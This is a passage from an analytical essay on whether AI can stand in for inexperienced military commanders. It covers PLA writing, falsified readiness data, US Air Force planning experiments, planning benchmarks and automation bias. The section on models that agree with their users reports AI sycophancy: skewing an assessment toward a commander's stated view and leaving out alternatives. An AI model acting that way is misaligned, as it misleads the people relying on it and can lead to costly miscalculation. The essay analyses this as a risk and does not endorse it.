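Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found more enthusiasm in the same newspaper. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) examined every article on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132 dealt with military AI, and 40 discussed its use in decision-making.

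Some of the writers Takagi read accept that current AI cannot replace people. Others expect it to take over in phases. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in the past. Later, the model would follow his guidance to write the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan and eventually the whole operational plan. In the last phase, AI would handle everything from planning to combat and dominate battlefield decisions. One argument for this forecast, which Takagi reports, is that AI had already beaten 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and might likewise surpass most commanders. The comparison is weak because an exam has set questions and an answer key, while a commander faces an opponent who can change the situation as he works.

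Takagi's findings conflict with Lim's less than they first appear to, because Lim's keywords identify statements about who holds authority, and a writer can give the commander authority today while expecting a machine to outthink him later. Lim says substitution receives "almost no support" in the paper but doesn't count the articles that predict it. Takagi read a much smaller set of articles for their arguments, so he was better placed to notice such predictions, though a single year of theory articles cannot show how common they are over time. He also found that PLA writers discuss the dangers of AI at length, including biased training data and unintended escalation. They remain hopeful because they expect AI to change warfare so much that many of today's problems will no longer matter.

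*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) described a debate in which Chinese writers already assumed that AI would command and make decisions jointly with human officers, each making up for the other's weaknesses. More recently, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, argued in the journal China Military Science that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in August 2026. Because a general made this argument in a leading military journal, the PLA's public position is less uniform than the newspaper counts suggest.

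More recent PLA Daily articles express both attitudes. In October 2026, an article on the direction of military intelligentization opened with Engels's remark that new technology changes warfare almost by force, often against the commander's will. Two weeks later, an article on uncertainty in command warned that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it. A December article called human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war.

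It is harder to tell how far the PLA has gone beyond writing about AI in command. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal and press articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They found reports of units using AI to manage logistics information, but only concepts for using it to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They list the use of AI to make up for commanders' shortcomings as a question to watch, so their review does not confirm that this is happening.

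One system reported since then comes close to it. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology built a "digital chief of staff" for battalion commanders and tried it in a simulated amphibious landing. The Ukrainian outlet Focus reported that the AI made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced officers. The Russian site VPK instead reported that five officers, each with 12 years of service, made decisions 43 percent faster with the system's help. In both accounts, the figure measures speed, not the quality of the decisions. According to Focus, the researchers acknowledged that the system has no baseline to work from if the commander is a novice or has no record of past decisions. It therefore works least well for the officers whom, on the argument in Foreign Affairs, it would be meant to replace.

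### How frightened officers could corrupt the data

Lim argues that purges make military data less reliable, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear learn that failure is dangerous. An officer with half his vehicles broken has a reason to report them all as working, and his superior has the same reason to pass the figure up unchanged. A decision-support system then treats the false figure as fact, both when it estimates what units can do today and when developers train it on old reports. Headquarters receives a readiness estimate or a recommended plan that contains the original falsehood but looks like the result of a calculation.

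Parts of this argument predate Lim. Pierce expected inflated readiness reports, and Christopher Nye argued that the destruction of officers' informal networks would leave Xi making decisions based on information cut off from reality. In March 2025, the Foreign Policy Research Institute warned that AI planning tools trained on politically filtered intelligence could give China an inflated sense of its advantage over Taiwan. Lim connects these points by tracing the false data to the purges and to the PLA's reports about itself.

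An invented example shows how such reports affect a plan. Five battalions each have 40 amphibious vehicles. The commanders of A and B report honestly how many of their vehicles work. The other three exaggerate, and the one with the fewest working vehicles exaggerates the most. The last column gives the fuel each battalion used in a week of training, assuming 100 litres per working vehicle.

| Battalion | Vehicles working | Vehicles reported working | Fuel used (litres) |
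|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 36 | 3,600 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 3,000 |
| C | 26 | 35 | 2,600 |
| D | 22 | 36 | 2,200 |
| E | 16 | 38 | 1,600 |
| Total | 130 | 175 | 13,000 |

The force as a whole looks 87.5 percent ready when the true figure is 65 percent. The headquarters asks its software to choose the three most ready battalions for a landing. It picks E, A and D, which together report 110 working vehicles out of 120, and rates the landing force 91.7 percent ready. These battalions actually have 74 working vehicles, or 61.7 percent. The best choice was A, B and C, with 92. The software calculated correctly from false numbers, and the staff may take the decimal point as a sign of precision.

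The exaggeration is uneven, so both the total and the ranking are wrong. B's commander, who told the truth, appears to run the worst battalion in the force. If every commander had exaggerated by a fifth, the software could have divided by 1.2 and still ranked the battalions correctly. Collecting more reports would not help, because averaging a month of daily figures removes random errors but not an error that the same officer repeats every morning.

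Training a model on such records does longer-lasting damage. Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers complain of a lack of real-world data, and a force without recent wars has few records of its units' performance apart from exercises. If units fabricate exercise results, a model may learn that a badly maintained battalion can cross a strait on schedule. Some researchers propose filling the gaps with synthetic data from simulations, but if developers base the simulated units' performance on the same reports, the synthetic data will contain the same exaggerations.

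The link between the purges and false reporting has the least direct evidence. The commission's rules against fabricated training results show that the leadership knows of such behaviour, but not that the purges increased it. Lim found that PLA Daily used the term for data fabrication six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, but the rise could reflect more cheating or a more public campaign against it. Supply reports in the US Army also have a poor reputation, although it has had no such purge. Fear can even make reports more accurate when officers expect them to be checked. An officer who expects an inspector to count his vehicles has good reason to report the broken ones.

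PLA Daily's writers discuss bad data often and with some skill. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to the quality or management of data, rising from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Some warn, for example, that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. But Lim found no article that connected bad data for military AI with officers who misreport under political pressure. He tried several combinations of search terms, but keyword searches can miss indirect hints, and writers in this press often have to be indirect. He leaves open whether officers fail to see the connection or cannot print it. He argues that even if they do see it, an army that cannot discuss a problem in its own press will find it harder to train against it or circulate a remedy.

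### Which systems depend on honest officers

Lim limits his claim to systems that rely on human reporting, such as readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. Software that finds submarines in sonar recordings does not use readiness reports. A frightened officer can lie about how many of his boats are fit for sea, but he has little reason to change the sound of a foreign submarine and usually no easy way to do it.

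Sensor data can still mislead. In a scripted exercise, radar accurately records ships sailing where everyone expected them to, so a model trained on those tracks learns how a predictable enemy behaves. Better sensors would not fix this, because the problem is the exercise itself. An adversary can also deliberately deceive sensors.

Lim thinks the applications most at risk are the ones the leadership finds most attractive because they are meant to make up for commanders it distrusts. This is only partly right, because the forecasting tools the PLA requested were to draw mostly on sources outside the armed forces, such as news and social media. Those sources have other faults, but they are not distorted by the fear of Chinese battalion commanders. The danger Lim describes is greatest for software that relies on data about the state of the PLA's own units, such as a tool that assigns battalions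 to a landing or the requested decision-making model for battalions and companies.

### Could AI expose the false reports?

The same software might also detect false reports, a possibility that Lim's essay doesn't mention. In the example, headquarters could divide each battalion's fuel use by the number of vehicles it reports as running. A and B come out at 100 litres per vehicle, C at 74, D at 61 and E at 42. E's figure is low enough to justify an inspection, even if headquarters doesn't know how many vehicles actually work. Maintenance records could confirm the suspicion if they show that E has ordered many gearboxes, and running hours transmitted automatically by engine sensors would be even harder to explain away.

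The PLA is building up records of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe its efforts to digitize logistics data and predict when equipment will need maintenance. Chinese state media also reported the use of AI to register and monitor the equipment for the September 2025 parade in Beijing. The PLA is thus acquiring the means to compare such records with its readiness reports, though none of this shows that it does so.

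The check depends on the second record being independent of the first. If E's commander also controls the clerk who enters the fuel figures, he can falsify both records. Once he learns how headquarters calculates the ratio, he could also leave a few engines idling all night to raise fuel use. Low fuel use may have an innocent explanation, such as a week spent in classrooms, so someone has to go and look before punishing anybody. An inspector who treats every anomaly as proof of a crime would give officers a new reason to tamper with the records.

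Cross-checking also works much better for equipment than for people, so the leadership could learn a good deal about its vehicles and still know very little about its officers' judgment. Fuel records can show that a vehicle moved, and flight logs can show that a pilot flew, but neither can show whether a major recognized a trap or whether the umpires had told him where the enemy would be.

A final difficulty is political. A system that exposes false readiness reports also exposes the generals who endorsed them, and perhaps a leader who has already announced that the force is ready. Discipline inspectors might welcome such a system, but a theatre commander who has promised a successful exercise would have strong reason to want it replaced.

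### Models that agree with their users

According to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, PLA Daily warned in June 2026 that AI models tend to cater to their users' preferences, sometimes endorsing obvious errors over facts. It called this a "severe threat". The tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, could cause distortion even if every report were true. PLA Daily attributed it to how developers train the models and to feedback from people. Developers commonly adjust a chatbot according to how people rate its answers, and since people often like to hear that they are right, the model can learn to agree with them.

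The article warned that in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming, a model could confirm a choice the commander had already made, distort the assessment to fit it and leave out alternatives, making miscalculation and losses more likely. The concern is practical because Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA has probably bought generative AI, which produces text and images, for intelligence work, and that PLA and industry developers have very likely adapted foreign and domestic language models for the same purpose. Sycophancy is mainly a risk with these models because an officer tells them what he thinks when he asks a question, whereas a program that marks tanks in a satellite image is not given his opinion.

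Suppose the headquarters in the example knows from accurate figures that the three chosen battalions have only 74 working vehicles. The general writes that he believes the landing can go ahead on Friday and asks the model to check his reasoning. A sycophantic model may mention the shortage, then emphasise the value of surprise and the favourable tide. If he had written that he doubted the landing could succeed, the same model with the same figures might have put the shortage first. If the reports were false, the error would be in the numbers, and an otherwise honest model would give the general the same wrong answer whichever view he expressed.

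Fuel and maintenance records can expose a false report, but they do not correct a model that skews its assessment of accurate data toward the user's opinion. An officer can test for this sycophancy by asking the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, or by having a colleague ask it without stating an opinion. Developers can also train models to agree less readily. Sycophancy defeats the purpose of the software for a commander who lacks judgment, because he needs an assessment he cannot make himself and may instead get back his own first guess with supporting reasons.

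PLA Daily attributed sycophancy to technical causes, which fits Lim's view of what its writers can discuss. They can write that a model flatters a commander, but apparently not that his subordinates do the same out of fear and that their reports feed the model. A headquarters could easily have both problems at once. If battalion E falsely reports 38 working vehicles and the general wants to hear that the landing can go ahead, that figure would seem to justify a model output that agrees with him.

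## How good is AI at the planning and analysis that staff officers do?

The strongest evidence that AI can do a staff officer's work well comes from a US Air Force experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025, in which an AI tool planned faster and more reliably than military personnel.

### The case from Nellis

The experiment was the third in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), hosted by a Nellis Air Force Base battle laboratory. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools to generate courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Some problems were routine, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, and others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

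In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account from January 2026, Henley reports that the AI tools could take under a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, time and routes. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 percent of the time. Human planners typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

Memory explains part of the gap. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiment, says that people often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it.

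Most of the participants knew air operations, and the organizers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Both junior and senior people took part, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, including an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The test is therefore a poor comparison between software and skilled planners, but its result is more relevant to whether software can substitute for experience. Inexperienced officers also have to solve unfamiliar problems, and on such problems the best tool's success rate was twice that of the people.

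At the previous sprint, in July 2025, the developers of these tools sat beside air battle managers, who corrected the software as it took shape. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said this taught the vendors to speak the operators' language. A force with only a few excellent planners could use the same method to build some of their knowledge into a tool for hundreds of weaker officers.

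### What the 97 percent measured

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the raters, reports whether they knew which plans came from software, or gives the number of planners or plans. The 97 percent could therefore be 29 of 30 plans or 970 of 1,000.

Henley does not define "viable" either. An essay on headquarters staffing in War on the Rocks explains a viable plan as one that could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A rating based on this minimum standard would treat three routes to a target as equally good if they all left a bomber enough fuel to get home, even though the best choice could depend on where the enemy is about to move his air defences.

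The comparison also sets the best of seven tools, at 97 percent, against typical human performance, at 48 percent. Henley gives no viability figures for the other six tools. According to Ohlund, before the best tool used the briefing, the company behind it had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the software could handle. In a real headquarters, someone would have to do this while the situation was changing, and would need enough experience to know which details mattered.

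The operators were more measured about the results. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some of the machine plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A plan can rate highly for viability and still need improvement, but an officer has to know what the remaining 20 percent should contain.

Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also pointed out that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If software performed all 13 steps and got each right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, only about 67 percent of plans would be error-free. By the same calculation, people who got each step right 48 percent of the time would almost never produce an error-free plan. Real staffs produce sound plans because people catch one another's mistakes between steps,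 and a fully automated sequence would also need a way to catch them.

### Plans that would not have worked

In the July sprint, DASH 2, people and software chose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, said some of the software's plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target in cloudy weather. An officer who did not know how cloud affects infrared sensors could easily approve such a plan.

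The Air Force's published summary was more positive. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people, although developers had only two weeks to build it. This is consistent with Claude's remarks, because human planners make mistakes too. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent in one case.

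Because AI tools generate solutions quickly, they can also produce many invalid ones. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those 300 are valid, 90 are invalid, and even at 90 percent, 30 are. No officer can check them all, so how useful such a tool is depends on whether the few options it ranks highest are sound. Henley gives no separate error rate for those.

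Better data could have prevented some of the errors. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the laboratory at the time, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some software decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables. A person would have considered the weather without being told. At DASH 3 the simulation still did not fully include weather, and people added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97 percent rating therefore does not show that the software had learned to avoid the infrared mistake.

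In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. The first suggested possible actions against a target, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and the third built courses of action around the matches. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Captain Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. The software may not account for all of that improvement, because the team had also gained a week's practice and developers had changed the tools in response to operators' comments. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data were still being analyzed, and neither article gives a viability rate for the linked tools.

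Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another 2026 sprint. Ohlund says in the article that the experiments are moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those problems would be a better test of judgment, but the article contains no figures on how well the software handled them.

### Language models as staff officers

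Developers built the Nellis tools for narrow tasks with prepared data. A staff officer with a general language model is more likely to give it a stack of documents and ask it to identify the problem. The US military calls this mission analysis, and staffs do it before they draft courses of action.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several of the strongest available in autumn 2026, on this kind of staff work. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI products to the Pentagon. They used ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for what the models' briefs should contain or avoid. A language model graded the briefs, after the researchers checked that it agreed with four qualified planners at least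 as well as the planners agreed with one another.

In one scenario, the United States declares a no-fly zone to protect Cuban civilians, and the staff also has orders to prepare plans for regime change in case the president later wants them. A good brief should explain that the staff must keep these plans separate from the no-fly zone, because any sign of them would help Havana, Moscow and Beijing present the zone as a pretext for invasion. The documents contain the facts behind this conclusion, but the model has to identify them as important.

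The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer a planning judgment. Models met 72 percent of the requirements for listing the constraints on an operation, but only 31 percent for working out what information the commander would need to make decisions. Most failures were omissions, but a typical brief also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed, such as treating an attribution made with moderate confidence as confirmed fact.

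The score of 62 percent does not show that the models are worse than officers, because the researchers did not give the task to a human staff. People would probably miss many items too, since each scenario had about 126 on average and briefs were limited to 3,000 words, or about 24 words per item. The four planners agreed only moderately when they graded the same briefs, so some of the requirements are evidently open to interpretation.

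Every model did worse on inference than on stated facts, and the weakness in anticipating the commander's decisions appeared even in briefs under the word limit. An inexperienced officer would therefore get more help with summarising the documents than with deciding what follows from them. Such an officer may also find omissions harder to notice than false statements.

A model can also stop working for reasons unrelated to its planning ability. The content filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief it wrote for one of the ten crises and four out of five for another, which usually means a safety system reacted to the subject. In the remaining crises, the model did about as well as the leading group. A headquarters that had let its own planning skills lapse would have no backup if its model were cut off like this during a war.

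*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations from real wars since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. It scored how well the models chose targets, used resources, timed their actions and protected their own forces. Performance fell sharply in complex terrain, when one side was much stronger, and when the researchers withheld information. Models small enough to run on a device at the front violated the law of war in nearly 70 percent of cases. A unit may have to rely on such models if an enemy cuts its connection to the larger ones, which need a data centre. Asking models to reason step by step before recommending an action reduced violations.

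One American unit had a similar result with terrain in practice. Colonel Ryan Bell commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that has introduced AI in all its staff sections. He says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space and are therefore "not good for developing course of action". This is only one commander's opinion, but it comes from daily staff work. It is compatible with the good result at Nellis, where developers had built tools specifically for routes and fuel.

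Trials at staff colleges have been more encouraging. A Small Wars Journal article on an experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College concluded that AI speeds up mission analysis, especially work with long texts, and can fill gaps in a staff's expertise. People still had to check its output for realism, deal with graphics and make the final judgment. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), also in Small Wars Journal, makes a similar case for using language models when a staff plays through a course of action against an imagined enemy. Students at the college are mostly majors with about ten years' service, so they could do much of the checking. The result might not hold for a staff of newly promoted captains.

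At the Marine Corps' equivalent college, students were more likely to use a language model during mission analysis than later in planning, according to War on the Rocks. The article links this to the early need to produce many ideas before narrowing them down. A model that suggests twenty possible problems can be useful even if twelve are irrelevant, as long as the officers can tell which twelve. Mistakes matter more when officers are choosing between two finished plans.

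These trials are much more demanding for software than earlier ones were. In 2024 researchers presented COA-GPT, a system built on GPT-4 Turbo, whose main attraction was that it could turn text or images about a mission into courses of action within seconds. Almost any current model can do that. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, uses COA-GPT to warn against judging plans by whatever is easiest to count. The warning also applies to COA-GPT's successors. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated the numbers, and the count was a poor guide to the enemy's will to continue. If developers tune a planning tool to maximise enemy losses, it could repeat this mistake much faster.

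### Which limits would a stronger model remove?

Models have improved quickly, so the weaknesses of one year's software are a poor guide to what the next year's software can do. CSET set out the main limits of decision-support systems in a 2025 framework. Some come from weak software and should shrink as models improve, but others come from missing information that a better model cannot supply.

Predictions about physical events have the most room for improvement. Whether a bomber can reach its target and return depends on known quantities such as fuel, distance and wind. Developers can add weather data and rules about sensors, which should make the infrared mistake from DASH 2 rare. Much of what the Nellis raters counted as viability seems to depend on physical predictions like these, which helps explain why the best tool scored so well.

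How well a model handles context shift depends on both the model and the information it has. Stronger models have learned from more varied material and cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Users can also give them new facts, as the Nellis organizers did with their 20-page briefing. A model that has never encountered a certain jammer can read its specifications and adjust the plan. But if the enemy introduces a jammer that nobody has described yet, the model may keep planning as if the radios will work.

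The low scores for inference in *MA-Bench* should improve with better models, because the experts asked only for judgments that a competent planner could reach from the documents and military doctrine. A model that met 90 percent of the experts' requirements would be a much better assistant, but it would still not have shown that it could predict an enemy's actions, because the test ends before any enemy responds.

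An enemy can hide his plans even from better software, and he may not have decided what to do when the forecast is made. He will also react to the other side's moves, so acting on a forecast can make it wrong. For example, a column expected at the northern bridge may turn south once its commander sees defenders arriving in the north. A stronger model could still help by weighing the available clues more consistently and suggesting possibilities that a tired staff had overlooked. It might also estimate the odds of each enemy action more accurately, but its forecasts would still be uncertain.

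More computing power would not fix the shortage of data about war. CSET suggests that traditional intelligence methods may be more valuable where data is scarce, because analysts who know the context well can draw conclusions from a few clues. Current language models can do some of this, since they can read histories and reports in addition to tables of figures. It is difficult to measure how well they do it against a real opponent, because wars between major powers are rare.

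More capable AI could worsen the problem of officers using general-purpose products for untested tasks. An officer who has seen a model do ten tasks well has good reason to try it on an eleventh. CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their units may use a system, but they can do this only if someone has measured how the system performs on each kind of task.

### What the Pentagon introduced in 2026

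The purposes of the Pentagon's newest systems are clear, but there is little published evidence of how well they work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with little supervision). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project. The contractors include Palantir, whose software underpins the Maven Smart System, and a newer company, Lumbra.

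The announcement says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that it will undergo rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout development and fielding. It says options arrive "within seconds" but gives no accuracy rate and no comparison with a human staff. A commander would also want to know how often the agents miss an important development or report one that has not happened.

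Even the Pentagon may find it difficult to measure how well AI does this work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an intelligence security official, who does not work on the program, as saying that many offices were enthusiastically building their own agents. The official said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

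The same article cites a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, the small unit of text it processes, so it will make things up when a task is too complex. This may be true of a model working alone, but an agent can pass a difficult calculation to ordinary software. Sikka's argument is a reason to test agents on complex tasks, though it doesn't show how well Agent Network will perform on them.

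The Pentagon's leaders sound more certain. In written testimony to Congress in May 2026, the department's chief digital and AI officer wrote that Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare (Stanley, 2026). "The question now is not whether it works", he added, but how to extend it to more than three million users. The campaign, however, is weak evidence for the quality of an AI system's advice, because American forces also had superior aircraft and experienced planners, and nobody can rerun it without the software to see what the software contributed.

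ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, joined the department's GenAI.mil platform in August 2026. War on the Rocks says it is meant for planning and logistics work that involves many documents. A notice from the Air Force Personnel Center lists it alongside Google's Gemini and a version of xAI's Grok. Neither source reports how well ChatGPT Mil performs on staff work.

*MA-Bench* provides the nearest available measurement, though it tested commercial models and the military versions may differ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes of any model, about three per brief, and roughly half of those were critical. Grok 4.6 had the second-highest overall score. But every brief in the test left out between two fifths and two thirds of what the experts wanted a planning staff to work out.

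## Do inexperienced officers notice when the machine is wrong?

Inexperienced people usually miss more of a machine's errors than experienced people do, but they also tend to gain more from it when it is right. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare beginners with specialists and check both against a known answer. Whether software helps an inexperienced officer depends on whether these gains outweigh the harm from missed errors, and therefore on how often the software is wrong.

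### A formula for a choice between two options

Suppose an officer must decide whether a radar contact is friendly or hostile. The machine is right with probability *a*. When it is wrong, the officer corrects a share *c* of its errors, and when it is right, he wrongly overrides a share *w* of its answers. The probability that the final answer is right, or joint accuracy, is:

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

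The first term covers the right answers he leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong answers he corrects.

In an invented example, an expert officer corrects 60 percent of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.6) and wrongly overrides 4 percent of its right answers (*w* = 0.04). A novice nearly always defers, so he corrects only 10 percent of the errors (*c* = 0.1) but wrongly overrides only 1 percent of the right answers (*w* = 0.01). If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the joint accuracy of the expert and the machine is 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.924. The table gives the results for three machines, assuming that the novice would be right 70 percent of the time on his own.

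| Machine's accuracy | Expert with machine | Novice with machine | Novice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81.6% | 63.4% | 70% |
| 90% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 70% |
| 98% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 70% |

The novice performs almost as well as the expert when the machine is right 90 percent of the time. When it is right only 60 percent of the time, he does worse than he would without it, because he gives up sound judgments of his own to follow bad advice. The machine starts to help this novice once it is right about 67 percent of the time.

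When the machine is right 98 percent of the time, the novice does better than the expert, who now introduces more errors than he corrects. A person improves on the machine's accuracy, *a*, only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of the machine's wrong answers he corrects and *w* is the share of its right answers he spoils. The expert's ratio is 15, so he no longer improves on the machine once it is right about 94 percent of the time. Experience is therefore a poor reason to let an officer overrule a very reliable system whenever he likes.

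In practice, *c* and *w* depend on the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So better software may make users less likely to catch its remaining errors.

A good average can also hide the harm. Suppose a novice faces 90 routine decisions and 10 unfamiliar ones, and the machine is right 90 percent of the time on the routine ones and 60 percent on the others. The novice gets about 87 of the 100 right with the machine and 70 without it. His superiors would probably be pleased, even though he did slightly worse on the ten unfamiliar decisions than he would have alone. An army that trains for decades and rarely fights could build up a long record of good averages like this before it met many unfamiliar cases.

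### Radiologists with bad advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured something close to *c* and *w*. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers controlled the suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

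| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, although even they were wrong more than half the time.

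The middle column corresponds to 1 − *w* in the formula and the last column to *c*. The advice was right in 28 of the 40 later cases, so *a* is 0.70. Joint accuracy is therefore about 62 percent for the inexperienced group and 71 percent for the very experienced group. The inexperienced group would have done better by copying every suggestion, with 70 percent accuracy.

These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary hospital work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a real product. The researchers also did not test how the radiologists performed without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication. Beginners might have misjudged some of the 12 images even without it.

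Other experiments have found smaller effects in the same direction. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* compared radiography students with qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percent among the students and 4.3 percent among the radiographers. The AI still improved overall accuracy in both groups, even though it performed poorly.

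A beginner can also recognise a situation correctly and still follow the machine's wrong advice on how to respond. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents, doctors still training in their specialty, saw wrong risk estimates for breast patients. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3 percent of evaluations. A young officer might likewise see that an enemy column is withdrawing, then approve a machine's plan to meet an attack. A test of how well officers read the situation would not reveal this problem.

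### What novices gain

The most encouraging result for substitution comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart, which allowed a comparison that the mammography experiment lacked.

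The three least experienced readers had worked in the specialty for a year or less. They found 69 percent of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI. The six readers with more experience found at least 94 percent with or without it. The tool raised the beginners' detection rate to that of specialists and cut their average reading time from 228 seconds to 164.

But the beginners also believed the software's false alarms. In half the scans, it had marked at least one aneurysm that did not exist. The beginners rated 63 percent of these falsely marked places as certainly normal without AI, but only 23 percent with it. They recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false findings with AI, up from nine without it. The most experienced readers rated 63 percent of the places as certainly normal both with and without AI. The share of healthy patients whom the beginners correctly cleared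 fell from 81 to 66 percent with AI, though with three readers and so few scans this drop could be due to chance.

Most of the radiologists thought it worth doing extra scans to miss fewer aneurysms, because a missed aneurysm can kill and an extra scan usually does little harm. The formula counts both kinds of error equally, so it can't be used to judge whether fewer misses justify more false alarms. An air defence officer has a harder choice, since a missed missile may kill his own unit and a false alarm may lead him to kill a friendly crew.

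False alarms also matter more in ordinary use than in an experiment where half the cases contain an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues put the share of people with a brain aneurysm at about 2 percent. If a system correctly classified 90 percent of people with an aneurysm and 90 percent of people without one, then among 1,000 people it would flag 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 98 of the 980 without. So 98 of its 116 alarms would be false. Software that warns of surprise attacks would have the same problem, because such attacks are rare. A novice who hears that the software is "90 percent accurate" could easily assume that nine out of ten alarms are real.

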